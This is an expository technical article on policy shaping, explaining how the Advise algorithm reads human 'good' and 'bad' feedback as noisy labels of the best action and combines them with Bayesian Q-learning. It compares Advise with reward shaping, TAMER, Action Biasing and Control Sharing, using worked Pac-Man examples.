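# Policy shaping: reading human feedback as labels of the best action

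## What does it mean to read "good" and "bad" as labels instead of rewards?

Policy shaping is a family of machine learning methods for teaching a program through simple human feedback. A person watches the program act and calls individual actions "good" or "bad", and the program treats each comment as evidence about which action is best. The older approach turns each comment into a number, say +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and the program tries to get the highest total. Both approaches belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The name "policy shaping" dates from 2013, when Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues argued in *Policy Shaping* that most earlier work had misread what people mean by their feedback. They introduced an algorithm called Advise that treats feedback as evidence about the best action.

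### A small game

One of the two games in that work, a simplified Pac-Man, illustrates the basic terms. Pac-Man moves on a five-by-five grid with some walls, two food pellets and one ghost. A learning program, called the agent, controls him. The state is the information the agent has at a given moment: Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and direction, and which pellets remain. The actions are the four moves (up, down, left, right). After every move the game gives an environment reward: +10 for eating a pellet, +500 for finishing the food, −500 when the ghost catches Pac-Man, and −1 for each step. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and the agent's task is to find the policy that earns the most reward over time.

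The hard part is maximizing reward over time, and the usual tool for this is the Q-value. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counted at a small discount. Suppose one pellet remains, two squares above Pac-Man, and the ghost is far away. Ignoring the discount, moving up is worth 508, which is 510 for the pellet and the win, minus one for each of the two steps. Moving down is worth 506 because it adds two steps, one down and one back. If the ghost were on the square below, moving down would be worth −501. An agent that knew the Q-values would pick the action with the largest one. But it has to estimate them over many games, and it plays badly until the estimates are decent. A person looking at the screen can see at once that Pac-Man should move up, which is why people have wanted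 to use human help in training.

### Two readings of one "good"

Pac-Man moves up, and the person watching (the trainer) presses a button that means "good". What should the agent do with it?

If the agent reads "good" as a reward, it adds a number to the game's own reward for the move and tries to maximize the total, which is called reward shaping. The word "good" doesn't determine how large that number should be. In a game where a win gives 500 points, praise worth +1 has little effect, while praise worth +1000 outweighs winning. When Griffith and colleagues built a reward-shaping agent for comparison, they had to find workable values by trial and error, and ended up with 100 for Pac-Man and 1 for a small version of Frogger.

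The number also affects the values of earlier moves, because an agent that learns Q-values credits each move with the value of the place it leads to. Once the agent expects 100 points of praise for moving up from a certain square, the move that brings it to that square gains 99 points (at a discount of 0.99 per step), and the move before that gains about 98. Praise for one move therefore also encourages the agent to go to the square where it was praised, which the trainer very likely did not intend.

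If the agent reads the same "good" as a label, it treats the feedback as a noisy statement that moving up was the best action in this state. A second "good" for the same move in the same state makes the agent more confident that moving up is best but adds no reward. A "bad" for that move cancels one "good". Neither label changes how the agent rates the moves that led to the square. The agent uses the labels to change its action probabilities directly, which is called policy shaping, and it still tries to maximize only the environment reward.

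Reading feedback as labels loses information about how bad a mistake is. Moving down in the first version of the example loses 2 points, and moving down into the ghost loses more than a thousand, yet both earn the same "bad". A trainer who gave numbers could at least try to show the difference. A "good" can also give the agent more information than a "bad". If only one move is best and the trainer never errs, one "good" identifies that move, while one "bad" rules out only one of the four.

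### What each reading asks of the trainer

One reason to read "good" and "bad" as labels is that a person can more reasonably be expected to supply labels than rewards. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) points out that a trainer whose feedback really is a reward can't just judge each move. The trainer has to estimate the whole sequence of rewards that will follow and choose numbers that add up correctly, so that the penalty for a move that creates a problem is larger than the total reward for all the sensible moves that later limit the damage.

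Reading feedback as rewards can easily go wrong. Suppose Pac-Man enters a dead end with a ghost behind him, and the trainer says "bad". He then escapes in four good moves, and the trainer says "good" after each one. If "good" is worth +1 and "bad" is worth −1, the mistake and the escape together earn +3. To prevent that, the trainer would have had to make the "bad" worse than −4, before anyone could know how many moves the escape would take. If the feedback is read as labels, the move into the dead end is simply marked wrong and the four moves out are marked right, so the trainer doesn't have to balance a total.

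Cederborg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of task. In the first, only the final state matters, so a trainer giving rewards would have to make their total independent of the path taken, which requires tracking an enormous amount of information. In the second, such as dancing, the actions themselves matter and the final state is always the same. A comment then refers to the step just danced, and the label reading is better "almost by definition". Dancing is an easy case for the label reading, but Pac-Man is much closer to the first kind of task, so the argument there has to rest on how much information a reward-giving trainer would need to track.

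The trainer still needs foresight. To say "bad" when Pac-Man enters the corridor, the trainer must see that the ghost will close it off. But the trainer doesn't have to assign numbers to the consequences or keep those numbers consistent over a whole game. Labeling the best action does require comparing it with the other three, and a trainer may well say "good" of a move that was acceptable but not the best.

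Whether people mean their feedback as labels is an empirical question, and the experiments that test it directly came after Advise. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments: Reinforcement or Communication?*, people trained a virtual animal, and two experiments favored a model of feedback as comment on actions over a model in which the learner maximizes reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues reached the conclusion stated in their title, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

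### From Cobot to policy shaping

The engineers who first connected people to reinforcement learners mostly assumed that human feedback was reward, because their algorithms were built to use reward. In 2000, a group at AT&T Labs gave learning abilities to Cobot, a software agent in LambdaMOO, a long-running text-based chat world. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes how Cobot chose every few minutes among nine actions, such as proposing a topic or introducing two users to each other, while anyone present could "reward" or "punish" it. Verbs like "hug" and "spank" also counted, but for less. Each of these gave a positive or negative number, which the learning algorithm passed back to earlier states and actions in the standard way. Over five months, 254 users gave feedback 3,171 times.

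Cobot did learn. One devoted user, responsible for 594 of the events, liked "roll calls", a local word game, and Cobot's policy for that user chose them with probability 0.99. Yet his average reward fell over the same months. Isbell and colleagues attribute this partly to shifting tastes and partly to satisfied users, who stopped commenting once he behaved as they wished. An agent that treats feedback as reward can therefore score worse even as its behaviour improves. If it treats feedback as information, the silence does no harm, because the earlier labels still hold.

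*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a framework from the University of Texas at Austin, falls between reading feedback as rewards and reading it as labels. It treats feedback as a number but doesn't sum it over time. The agent uses supervised learning (fitting a function to examples) to predict what number the trainer would give each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't look further ahead because the method relies on the trainer having already weighed the long-term effects. In Tetris, the agent cleared about 66 lines a game by its third game, while the comparison learners without a trainer cleared between zero and five. Several of those learners later far surpassed it, and the best cleared more than 586,000 lines a game after 3,000 games. Human feedback thus sped up early learning but left the agent well behind the best learners in the long run, so the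 obvious next step was to combine it with environment reward.

How human feedback and reward were combined mattered a good deal. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) took models of feedback from two trainers, one about average and one the best of 19, and tried eight ways of using them with a standard learner on Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The two methods that earned the most total reward changed only how the learner chose actions. A method that tried to turn the feedback into state values had very little effect. Knox and Stone took this as a hint that people's feedback ranks the actions within a state but contains little information about whether one state is better than another, though they allowed that the trainers might have adapted to TAMER. Adding the feedback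 to the reward performed fairly well in this first test.

Two years later it did not. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, repeated the comparison with the four techniques that had worked, added a second task (balancing a pole on a moving cart), and varied how strongly the feedback counted. The four differ in where the trainer's signal enters:

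- Reward shaping adds the predicted feedback to the environment reward.
- Q augmentation adds it to the Q-values wherever the agent uses them, in learning and in choosing.
- Action biasing adds it to the Q-values only at the moment of choice, so the estimates themselves stay clean.
- Control sharing lets the feedback model pick the action outright with some probability, and otherwise leaves the choice to the learner.

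Action biasing and control sharing beat the plain learner and the trainer's model alone on both tasks. Q augmentation did less well than those two, and reward shaping made no significant difference on the pole task. Knox and Stone concluded that a technique did better the more directly it affected the choice of action and the less it interfered with Q-value updates. These results are limited evidence by themselves, because both tasks were small and one of the two researchers trained the feedback model for the pole task, but they are consistent with the 2010 results.

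Griffith and colleagues accepted the finding that feedback works best when it acts on the policy, but thought the explanation incomplete. Perhaps it works best there because it was about the policy to begin with. Action biasing still converts "good" into a number of points, and someone has to choose that number and decide how fast its influence should fade. Their algorithm, Advise, skips the conversion. It counts the "right" and "wrong" labels for each action in each state, uses the counts to estimate the probability that the action is the best one, and combines the result with what the agent has learned from environment reward. A few months later, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) also proposed treating feedback as discrete communication, with a meaning that depends on the trainer's teaching strategy.

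### Consistency, likelihood and what Advise assumes

Advise describes a trainer with two quantities. Consistency, C, is the probability that a label is correct, meaning "right" for the best action and "wrong" for any other. Feedback likelihood, L, is the probability that the trainer gives a label after an action. With C = 0.8 and L = 0.5, which Griffith and colleagues treat as a moderate case, a hundred moves produce about fifty labels, about forty of them correct and ten incorrect.

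A trainer with C = 1 always labels actions correctly. At C = 0.5 the labels are random and carry no information. At C = 0, as Cederborg and colleagues note, the trainer is always wrong, which is as useful as always being right to an agent that knows it. C measures consistency rather than confidence, so a trainer who feels certain may have a C of 0.6. L affects only how quickly labels accumulate. Given enough time, an agent with a fair idea of C could find the best actions from labels alone, for any L above zero and any C other than 0.5.

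This tidy picture depends on several simplifications, most of which Griffith and colleagues state openly:

- The trainer knows the right answer. Mistakes arise in the channel between what the trainer means and what the agent receives, as if a finger had slipped on the button. A trainer who misunderstands the game doesn't fit this description.
- Each label refers to the action just taken. A real trainer reacts late, and by the time "bad" arrives Pac-Man may have made another move. Griffith and colleagues left this problem, known as credit assignment, for future work.
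- The trainer has one best action in mind for each state. Often there are several, as when two routes to a pellet are equally short. In their experiments Griffith and colleagues enforced the assumption by docking 10 points from the surplus best actions. The assumption does useful work, since it lets a "right" for up count against down, left and right as well.
- One value of C covers every state and every action, however obvious or subtle the choice, and silence tells the agent nothing.
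- Labels are independent of one another once the truth about the action is given. Cederborg and colleagues call this an approximation, because a person who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. Ten "wrong" labels from such a person enter the count as ten separate pieces of evidence, when they may be one mistake made ten times.

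## How does Advise turn labels into a probability for each action?

For every action in every state, Advise counts the "right" labels (n₊) and the "wrong" labels (n₋), then uses Bayes' rule to turn these counts into probabilities. The rule revises probabilities in light of evidence by multiplying each hypothesis's prior (how probable it seemed before the evidence) by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true), then rescaling the products so that they add to one.

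### One action at a time

In the Pac-Man position from the previous section, the last pellet is two squares above Pac-Man. Suppose the agent has moved up on four of its visits to this position, and a trainer with consistency C = 0.8 has labeled three of those moves "right" and one "wrong".

If up is the best move, each "right" had probability 0.8 and the "wrong" had probability 0.2, so the likelihood of the four labels, in the order they were given, is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024. If up is not the best move, the three "right" labels were mistakes, and the likelihood is 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. The labels are therefore sixteen times as probable if up is best. With a prior of one half, the probability that up is best is 0.1024 / (0.1024 + 0.0064), or 0.941.

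In general the likelihood is C^n₊ × (1−C)^n₋ if the action is best and (1−C)^n₊ × C^n₋ if it is not. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives

P(a is best) = C^n₊ (1−C)^n₋ / [ C^n₊ (1−C)^n₋ + (1−C)^n₊ C^n₋ ].

Now divide the top and the bottom by C^n₋ (1−C)^n₋. Only the difference n₊ − n₋ is left, which is the net label count Δ:

P(a is best) = C^Δ / [ C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ ].

This per-action formula uses only the labels given to the action in question. Only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters, so three "right" and one "wrong" carry the same weight as two "right", and so do twelve "right" and ten "wrong". A trainer who splits twelve to ten over one action is probably close to guessing, but the agent takes C as known, so it doesn't treat the trainer as less reliable when the labels disagree. Estimating C from the labels is a separate problem.

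The labels cancel only if the trainer is also equally reliable about good moves and bad ones. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, gave their agent separate error rates. The agent assumed the trainer would say "good" with probability 0.7 after an optimal action and 0.2 after any other, and "bad" with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6. A "good" then multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by 3.5, while a "bad" only halves them. One of each still raises the odds, so the agent has to keep both counts instead of only their difference.

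Cederborg and colleagues point out that the prior of one half is also an assumption. Applied separately to each of Pac-Man's four moves, it gives an expected two optimal moves before the agent has received any labels. That seems high for a game in which one step can run Pac-Man into the ghost.

### Exactly one best action

The agents in the 2013 experiments used a different formula, which Griffith and colleagues derived by assuming that each state has exactly one best action. With four moves (up, down, left and right), there are sixteen ways to mark each move as optimal or not, but only four of these ways mark exactly one move as optimal.

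Each of these four hypotheses now has to account for all the labels in the state. If up is the one best move, the labels on up came from a trainer judging a best move, and the labels on the other three came from a trainer judging moves that are not best. The likelihood is therefore

C^n₊(up) (1−C)^n₋(up) × the product, over the other moves j, of (1−C)^n₊(j) C^n₋(j).

The same trick works again. For every move, including up, divide by C^n₋ (1−C)^n₋. The divisor is the same whichever move is supposed to be the best, so dividing by it doesn't change how the hypotheses compare. What remains, for any action a, is the feedback policy π_F:

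π_F(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1−C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the expression's values have to be divided by their total to become probabilities. Suppose C = 0.8, up has Δ = 2, down has Δ = −1 (one "wrong"), and left and right have no labels. The expression gives 0.8² × 0.2⁻¹ = 3.2 for up, 0.05 for down, and 0.2 each for left and right. Dividing these by their total, 3.65, gives probabilities of 0.877 for up, 0.014 for down, and 0.055 each for left and right.

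The formula looks as though the agent has to do bookkeeping across all the actions, but it simplifies. Write T for the sum of Δ over all the actions in the state, including a. The sum over the others is T − Δ(a), so the expression equals

C^Δ(a) × (1−C)^(T−Δ(a)) = (1−C)^T × (C/(1−C))^Δ(a).

T is the same for every action, so the factor (1−C)^T disappears when the agent rescales. This leaves

π_F(a) ∝ (C/(1−C))^Δ(a).

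Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) write Advise in this shorter way in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, C/(1−C) is 4, so the four moves get weights of 4² = 16, 4⁻¹ = 0.25, 1 and 1. The weights add to 18.25, so the move with weight 16 again gets a probability of 16/18.25 = 0.877.

Taking logarithms gives the version that is easiest to think with. Define the label weight κ = ln(C/(1−C)). Then

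π_F(a) = e^(κΔ(a)) / the sum of e^(κΔ(b)) over all actions b.

This is a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. An action's score is its net label count multiplied by κ, so each "right" adds κ and each "wrong" subtracts κ.

Labels on the other actions still affect up's probability, because those actions are part of the total. Without the "wrong" on down, up would have a probability of 16/19, or 0.842. That one label raises it to 0.877. In the per-action formula, labels on down don't affect the probability that up is best.

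A reviewer of the 2013 work complained that the one-best formula violates the independence that the per-action formula had just assumed. The complaint is fair about the presentation, which moves from one formula to the other in a couple of sentences, but the mathematics is consistent. Both formulas assume that the trainer's mistakes are independent of each other given which actions are best (a questionable assumption in itself). They differ in what they assume before any labels arrive, since the per-action formula allows up and down both to be best and the one-best formula does not.

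The same reviewer also objected that Advise still turns feedback into a value by adding up labels into Δ. Griffith and colleagues replied that Δ serves to estimate how likely an action is to be the right one, and that Advise never combines it with the values the reinforcement learner computes. The softmax form supports their reply, because its multiplier κ depends only on the trainer's reliability. If every score in Pac-Man were ten times as large, a reward-shaping agent would need a new numerical value for praise, but κ would not change.

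### What one label is worth

Only κ converts labels into probabilities, so the table below shows how quickly it changes with C. The last column gives the net number of "right" labels a move needs to reach a probability of 0.95 when the three other moves have no labels.

| Consistency C | C/(1−C) | Label weight κ | Net labels needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 5 |
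| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 2 |

The table understates how much more feedback a poor trainer has to give, because a poor trainer's labels also cancel each other more often. A trainer with C = 0.8 who comments on the best move produces an average of 0.6 net "right" labels per comment, so three net labels take about five comments. At C = 0.55 the average is 0.1, so 21 net labels take about 210 comments, roughly forty times as many.

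κ grows without limit as C approaches 1, so a single "right" from a nearly perfect trainer is almost enough to establish that a move is the best one. Griffith and colleagues define C as strictly between 0 and 1. This is sensible because at exactly 1 the derivation breaks down if two labels on the same move disagree, since a perfect trainer could not have produced both.

Here is the four-move example again, with the same labels throughout and only the assumed consistency changing.

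| Move | Δ | C = 0.8 | C = 0.55 | C = 0.5 | C = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0.877 | 0.346 | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| Down | −1 | 0.014 | 0.190 | 0.25 | 0.660 |
| Left | 0 | 0.055 | 0.232 | 0.25 | 0.165 |
| Right | 0 | 0.055 | 0.232 | 0.25 | 0.165 |

At C = 0.55 the agent still favours up, but only slightly. At C = 0.5 the ratio C/(1−C) is 1 and κ is zero, so every action gets the same probability however many labels the trainer has given. The agent therefore ignores the trainer without needing a special rule.

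When C is below 0.5, κ is negative and each label counts as evidence for its opposite. An agent that believes C = 0.2 takes two net "right" labels for moving up as strong evidence against it, and the one "wrong" label for moving down makes down the most probable action. This is the correct response to a trainer who is usually wrong. Changing C to 1−C and flipping the sign of every Δ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a trainer who is right 20% of the time is as useful as one who is right 80% of the time, provided the agent knows which it has.

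*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) tested this in the small Pac-Man game with simulated trainers who commented on a fifth of the moves. When the agent estimated C for itself, trainers with C at 0.2 and 0.8 gave very similar learning curves, and the agent did better the further C was from 0.5. When the agent instead assumed that C was 0.8 for every trainer, the wrong assumption badly hurt its performance. The symmetry therefore holds, but it is of little help when C has to be chosen in advance.

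### Is there only one best action?

The assumption that each state has only one best action gives Advise much of its speed, but it is also the easiest part of the derivation to doubt. Another reviewer of the 2013 work called it "a bit too strong" and asked what would happen if a trainer wavered between two optimal actions.

Griffith and colleagues answered that Advise can use either formula, and that they chose the one-best version because it gets more information from each label: "a yes to one action is a no to other actions". They said that if a trainer approves several actions, those actions will still become more likely than the rest, but more slowly. They also expected that a person with several optimal actions to choose from would pick one far more often than the others.

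The claim about information is right and, if anything, too mild. Suppose the trainer labels only the move up, always "right", with C = 0.8, and the game's own rewards don't yet favour any move. Under the one-best formula, the probability of up is 0.571 after one label, 0.842 after two and 0.955 after three. The per-action formula gives up a score of 0.8 after one label but leaves the other three moves at 0.5 each, so when the agent rescales the four scores to choose a move, the probability of up is only 0.348. After two labels it is 0.385. More labels can't raise it past 0.4, because the score for up can't exceed 1 and the other three stay at 0.5. Criticism has much more effect under this formula. Three net "wrong" labels lower a move's score to 0.015, about a thirtieth of an unlabeled move's score, so the agent mostly learns from a trainer which moves to avoid.

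Griffith and colleagues' claim that learning is slower when several actions are approved also holds up. If up and left are equally good and the trainer praises each twice, the one-best formula gives each of them a probability of 0.471 and the other two moves 0.029 each. Four "right" labels on up alone would have raised its probability to 0.988. The two good moves still have a combined probability of 0.94, so the agent will usually pick one of them.

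Uneven counts can mislead the agent. If up has six net approvals and left has four, the agent assigns a probability of 0.941 to up and 0.059 to left. Two extra labels have made it nearly sure that up is better, although the trainer likes both moves. This loses no points when the moves are equally good, but it is a problem when a lenient trainer says "right" to any reasonable move. If the agent has tried a merely acceptable move ten times and the best move three times, and was praised every time, the net counts are 10 and 3. At C = 0.8, the acceptable move then gets more than sixteen thousand times the weight of the best one, because the count reflects how often the agent tried a move as much as what the trainer thought of it. Under the per-action formula, the two moves would score 1.00 and 0.98, which is much closer to what such a trainer meant.

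The 2013 experiments can't settle any of this, because they penalized surplus best actions by 10 points, which made the assumption of a single best action true. In Pac-Man, that penalty equals the points lost by taking ten extra steps, which is more than enough to break a tie.

Later work has used both formulas, usually without comment, so two results obtained with "Advise" may not come from the same calculation. Cederborg and colleagues used the per-action formula with C set to 0.7 for all their human trainers. Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues also used it in *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019), where an agent on a wearable device chose between low-power and high-power processing, and other sensors in the home acted as trainers. Their extension to several trainers keeps only the term C^Δ and drops the denominator.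 The resulting formula favours disapproved actions. For example, with C = 0.8, an action with Δ = 2 gets 0.64 and one with Δ = −1 gets 1.25. This is presumably a misprint, because the denominator differs between actions and so doesn't cancel in the rescaling as (1−C)^T does. The 2021 follow-up switched to the one-best formula, and its version for several trainers is correct.

Whether people pick one action depends partly on the game. In *Policy shaping in domains with multiple optimal policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues asked participants to train an agent on a grid where some optimal routes ran through a risky area. Of the participants, 60% preferred to steer the agent away from that area, and 40% stated no preference. Even though the risk was a good reason to choose, a large minority would apparently be content with either route. Griffith and colleagues' expectation that people will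 pick one action looks about half right.

A trainer who insists on one route may even help. Sahni and colleagues also ran simulated trainers on a grid with two equally short paths to a goal, one of them lined with pits that ended the game at a cost of 10 points. One trainer approved every optimal move on both paths, while others approved only one path at the point where the two divided. Agents learned fastest from the trainer who favoured the safe path, but they also learned faster from the trainer who favoured the path along the pits than from the one who approved both. The agent's average reward stayed measurably below the optimum until episode 109 with the pit-path trainer, and until episode 177 with the trainer who approved both. Sahni and colleagues suggest that a single recommended path leaves the agent with far less of the grid to explore. They found that the best strategy varied with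 the risk, the number of optimal policies and the amount of chance in the game, so approving only one path is not always best.

Assuming a single best action causes another problem, unrelated to the trainer's preferences. The agent can't distinguish two equally good moves from two moves it knows too little about, because it gives an even split in both cases. This matters if the agent uses its uncertainty to decide where to ask for labels, as the agents of Erskine and colleagues do. In Pac-Man, where a wrong turn near the ghost is fatal, asking about the most uncertain moves gave a total learning score of 661, against 632 for asking about randomly chosen ones. In a taxi game with many workable routes, the two methods scored about the same (210 and 209). Erskine and colleagues suspect that in such games the uncertainty is spread over several acceptable actions. To test this, they built four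 versions of Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling into a hole. Asking about uncertain moves helped only a little on an open map with several solutions (34.8 against 32.9) and helped most on the most constrained map, a maze (26.4 against 19.1).

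## How are the labels combined with what the agent learns for itself?

An Advise agent chooses each move using both the human labels and the reward it has collected from playing the game. The feedback policy π_F gives the probability that each action is the best one, based on the labels alone. To combine the labels with reward, the agent needs the same probabilities estimated from reward, which the learned policy π_R provides.

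### A distribution for every Q-value

Ordinary Q-learning can't supply π_R, because it keeps a single estimate for each action. If the estimates are 450 for down and 400 for up, down looks better, but the agent can't tell from them whether it has tried up a hundred times or once. Griffith and colleagues therefore built Advise on *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998), which replaces each estimate with a probability distribution over the action's possible Q-values.

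The total reward that follows a move varies from game to game. Bayesian Q-learning assumes that these totals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose mean (the Q-value) and spread the agent doesn't know. For each action in each state, the agent stores four numbers: μ₀, its best guess of the mean; λ, roughly the number of observations behind that guess; and α and β, which describe the spread of the totals. The agent updates them after every move. Its uncertainty about the Q-value, expressed as a variance, is β/(λ(α−1)), so it shrinks as λ grows.

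Suppose the agent has rarely gone up, and its distribution for up is centred on 400 with a standard deviation of 100. It knows more about going down, and that distribution is centred on 450 with a standard deviation of 20. If the agent draws one random value from each distribution, the value for up is higher about 31% of the time. The probability that up is the better of the two is therefore about 0.31, even though its estimate is 50 points lower.

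With four moves, the agent draws a value from each of the four distributions, notes which move has the highest value, and repeats this many times. If up is highest in 100 of 1,000 rounds, down in 600, left in 200 and right in 100, then π_R is 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. An agent that learns from reward alone doesn't need to count because, as Dearden and colleagues point out, drawing once and taking the highest move already selects each move with the right probability. Advise needs the probabilities themselves because it multiplies them by the probabilities it derives from the human's labels.

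Dearden and colleagues also note a drawback of this procedure. It ignores how much better the best action is, so a move that is likely to be best by 2 points gets the same probability as one that is equally likely to be best by 500. Labels leave out the size of a mistake too, so neither of the policies that Advise combines reflects how much the choice matters.

### Multiplying the two policies

Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products so that they add to one:

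π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a).

Bayes' rule combines the labels with the rewards. The probability that an action is best, given both, is proportional to its prior, times the probability of the rewards if it is best, times the probability of the labels if it is best. Separating the last two factors requires the rewards and labels to be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know which action is best, the rewards give no further information about the labels. The priors must also be equal across actions. Otherwise, multiplying the agent's own policy by the policy derived from the labels counts the prior twice, because each policy already includes it.

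In the four-move example from before, up has two net "right" labels and down has one "wrong" label. The agent's own experience favours down, say because the ghost caught Pac-Man in a couple of early games when he went up.

| Move | Δ | π_R | π_F at C = 0.8 | Combined at C = 0.8 | Combined at C = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0.1 | 0.877 | 0.780 | 0.159 |
| Down | −1 | 0.6 | 0.014 | 0.073 | 0.522 |
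| Left | 0 | 0.2 | 0.055 | 0.098 | 0.213 |
| Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.106 |

The rewards alone give odds of 6 to 1 for down over up. Up has three more net labels than down, and at C = 0.8 each of these multiplies the odds for up by 4, or 64 in total. The combined odds are 64 to 6, or nearly 11 to 1, for up. At C = 0.55 each label multiplies the odds by only 1.22, or 1.8 in total, so down stays well ahead and the combined policy is close to π_R.

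The simulated trainer in the 2013 experiments met the independence condition because a person had marked the best move in every state beforehand. A human trainer who reacts to what happens on the screen may not meet it. Suppose Pac-Man correctly moves up, but the ghost happens to turn the same way and catches him, and the trainer says "wrong". The agent then multiplies the 500-point loss and the "wrong" as two separate pieces of evidence against moving up, although the same unlucky turn of the ghost caused both.

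### Labels as a bonus at the moment of choice

Some agents get π_R from a softmax of their Q-values and keep no distributions. The agent that Cederborg and colleagues gave to their human trainers did this. It chose each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the temperature τ sets how readily the agent tries moves that look worse. If such an agent uses the one-best form of the feedback policy, in which an action's weight is e^(κΔ), the product becomes e^(Q/τ + κΔ). Taking logarithms gives

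ln π(a) = Q(a)/τ + κΔ(a) + constant,

where the constant is the same for every action. The agent therefore chooses as if the Q-value were Q + τκΔ. Each net "right" is a bonus of τκ points, which comes to about 2.1 points at C = 0.8 and the τ of 1.5 that Cederborg and colleagues used. The bonus exists only while the agent is choosing. It never enters the Q-values, so it doesn't spread to earlier states.

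In the position where up is worth 508 points and down 506, a single mistaken "right" for down makes down very slightly more probable than up. With the ghost on the square below, down is worth −501, and the trainer would have to make nearly 500 such mistakes before the agent preferred it. In this form, labels can decide between moves of similar value but have little effect when one move is fatal, because the method takes into account the difference in points, which the sampling version ignores. But e^(Q/τ) is not the probability that an action is best. Cederborg and colleagues tuned τ to make a Q-learner explore well without a trainer, which is no reason to think it weighs points against labels correctly.

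The log form is also exact only for the one-best formula, and Cederborg and colleagues used the per-action one. Under the per-action formula, praise can at most double a move's weight, so the bonus at τ = 1.5 never exceeds about one point.

The log form also qualifies Griffith and colleagues' reply to the reviewer who called label counts values. An agent with a softmax policy doesn't use Δ to update its Q-values, but it adds a multiple of Δ to each Q-value when it picks a move. So the reviewer was right about the arithmetic. Still, nobody has to decide how many points a "right" is worth, because κ comes from the trainer's reliability and the agent would need τ even without a trainer.

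### Action Biasing and Control Sharing

A sum of a Q-value and a bonus, used only at the moment of choice, is also what Action Biasing computes. Griffith and colleagues conceded the resemblance to their reviewers, and said that their main theoretical contribution was a probabilistic reading of feedback that does away with the tuning. The two methods differ in how they arrive at the bonus. In the version of Action Biasing that Griffith and colleagues built for comparison, the agent works as follows:

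1. When the trainer labels a move, the agent stores a number for it in a table H: r_h for "right" and −r_h for "wrong".
2. A second table, B, holds the influence of feedback on each move. A label raises the move's B by an amount b, and every time step without a label lowers it by d.
3. The agent takes the move with the highest value of Q + B × H.

They set r_h to 100, b to 1 and d to 0.001. Suppose the agent's estimates are 480 for up and 500 for down, and the trainer says "right" once after a move up. Up now scores 580, so the agent goes up every time. After 800 steps without another label, the bonus has shrunk to 20 and the two moves are tied at 500. After that the agent goes down again, unless its estimates have changed in the meantime, and after 1,000 steps the bonus is gone. A first label adds the same 100 points whether the trainer is right 55% or 99% of the time. Under Advise, it would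 multiply the odds on up by 1.22 for the 55% trainer and by 99 for the 99% trainer.

Control Sharing uses the same tables but adds nothing to the Q-values. With probability B (capped at 1), the agent takes the move with the highest H, and otherwise it follows Bayesian Q-learning. After one label B is 1, so the agent does whatever the trainer last favoured. After 500 steps without a label, it does so half the time. The size of r_h makes no difference, because only the ranking of moves by H affects the choice.

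A Control Sharing agent, though, follows only one source at a time. Griffith and colleagues note that this would remain true even if B matched the reliability of the feedback exactly. Suppose the labels have narrowed the choice to up or left, with equal probability, and the rewards have narrowed it to up or down. Multiplying the probabilities leaves only up. An agent that tosses a coin between the two sources goes up only half the time, and otherwise goes left or down. Knox and Stone had also noticed that a learner jumping between two policies behaves erratically, which makes it harder for a trainer to give clear feedback.

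Both methods need the decay because human feedback is imperfect, so its influence has to fade for the agent to reach the best policy for the environment reward. In the 2010 tests, Knox and Stone shrank the weight by 2% after every game, which halves it about every 34 games. In 2012 they made the influence grow in situations similar to those the trainer had recently commented on, and fade once the training stopped. The right rate of fading depends on how long the agent takes to learn, so settings of b and d that suit a small game will fail in a large one, where the bonus runs out before the agent has learned enough to do without it. Advise has no decay schedule. The agent needs one number, Ĉ, its estimate of the trainer's consistency, which doesn't depend on the size of the game.

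One advantage of fading is that old advice loses its influence. A reviewer asked how Advise would handle the way people train animals. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for coming near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that labels mostly steer exploration, and that once the trainer stops praising the early steps, the policy learned from reward should produce the right behaviour. That may take a long time, because Advise never discards a label. At Ĉ = 0.8, ten net "right" labels for touching the chain give odds of about a million to one in favour of touching it, and the agent's own evidence has to outweigh them before it prefers to pull.

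### Equal weight and an overconfident learner

The reviewer who described label counts as values also thought the multiplication was too crude. The reviewer wrote that it gives both policies equal weight even if one is less reliable, and that weighting the feedback by C would be better. Griffith and colleagues answered that C already weights the feedback, and that the precision of the Q-value distributions does the same for π_R.

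In the worked example, an unreliable trainer produces a nearly flat π_F. Multiplying by a nearly flat policy changes almost nothing, which is why the last column of the table is so close to π_R. When an agent has learned nothing yet, π_R is flat and the combined policy equals π_F. The more sharply a source separates the actions, the more it affects the combined policy, so the method already does what the reviewer proposed.

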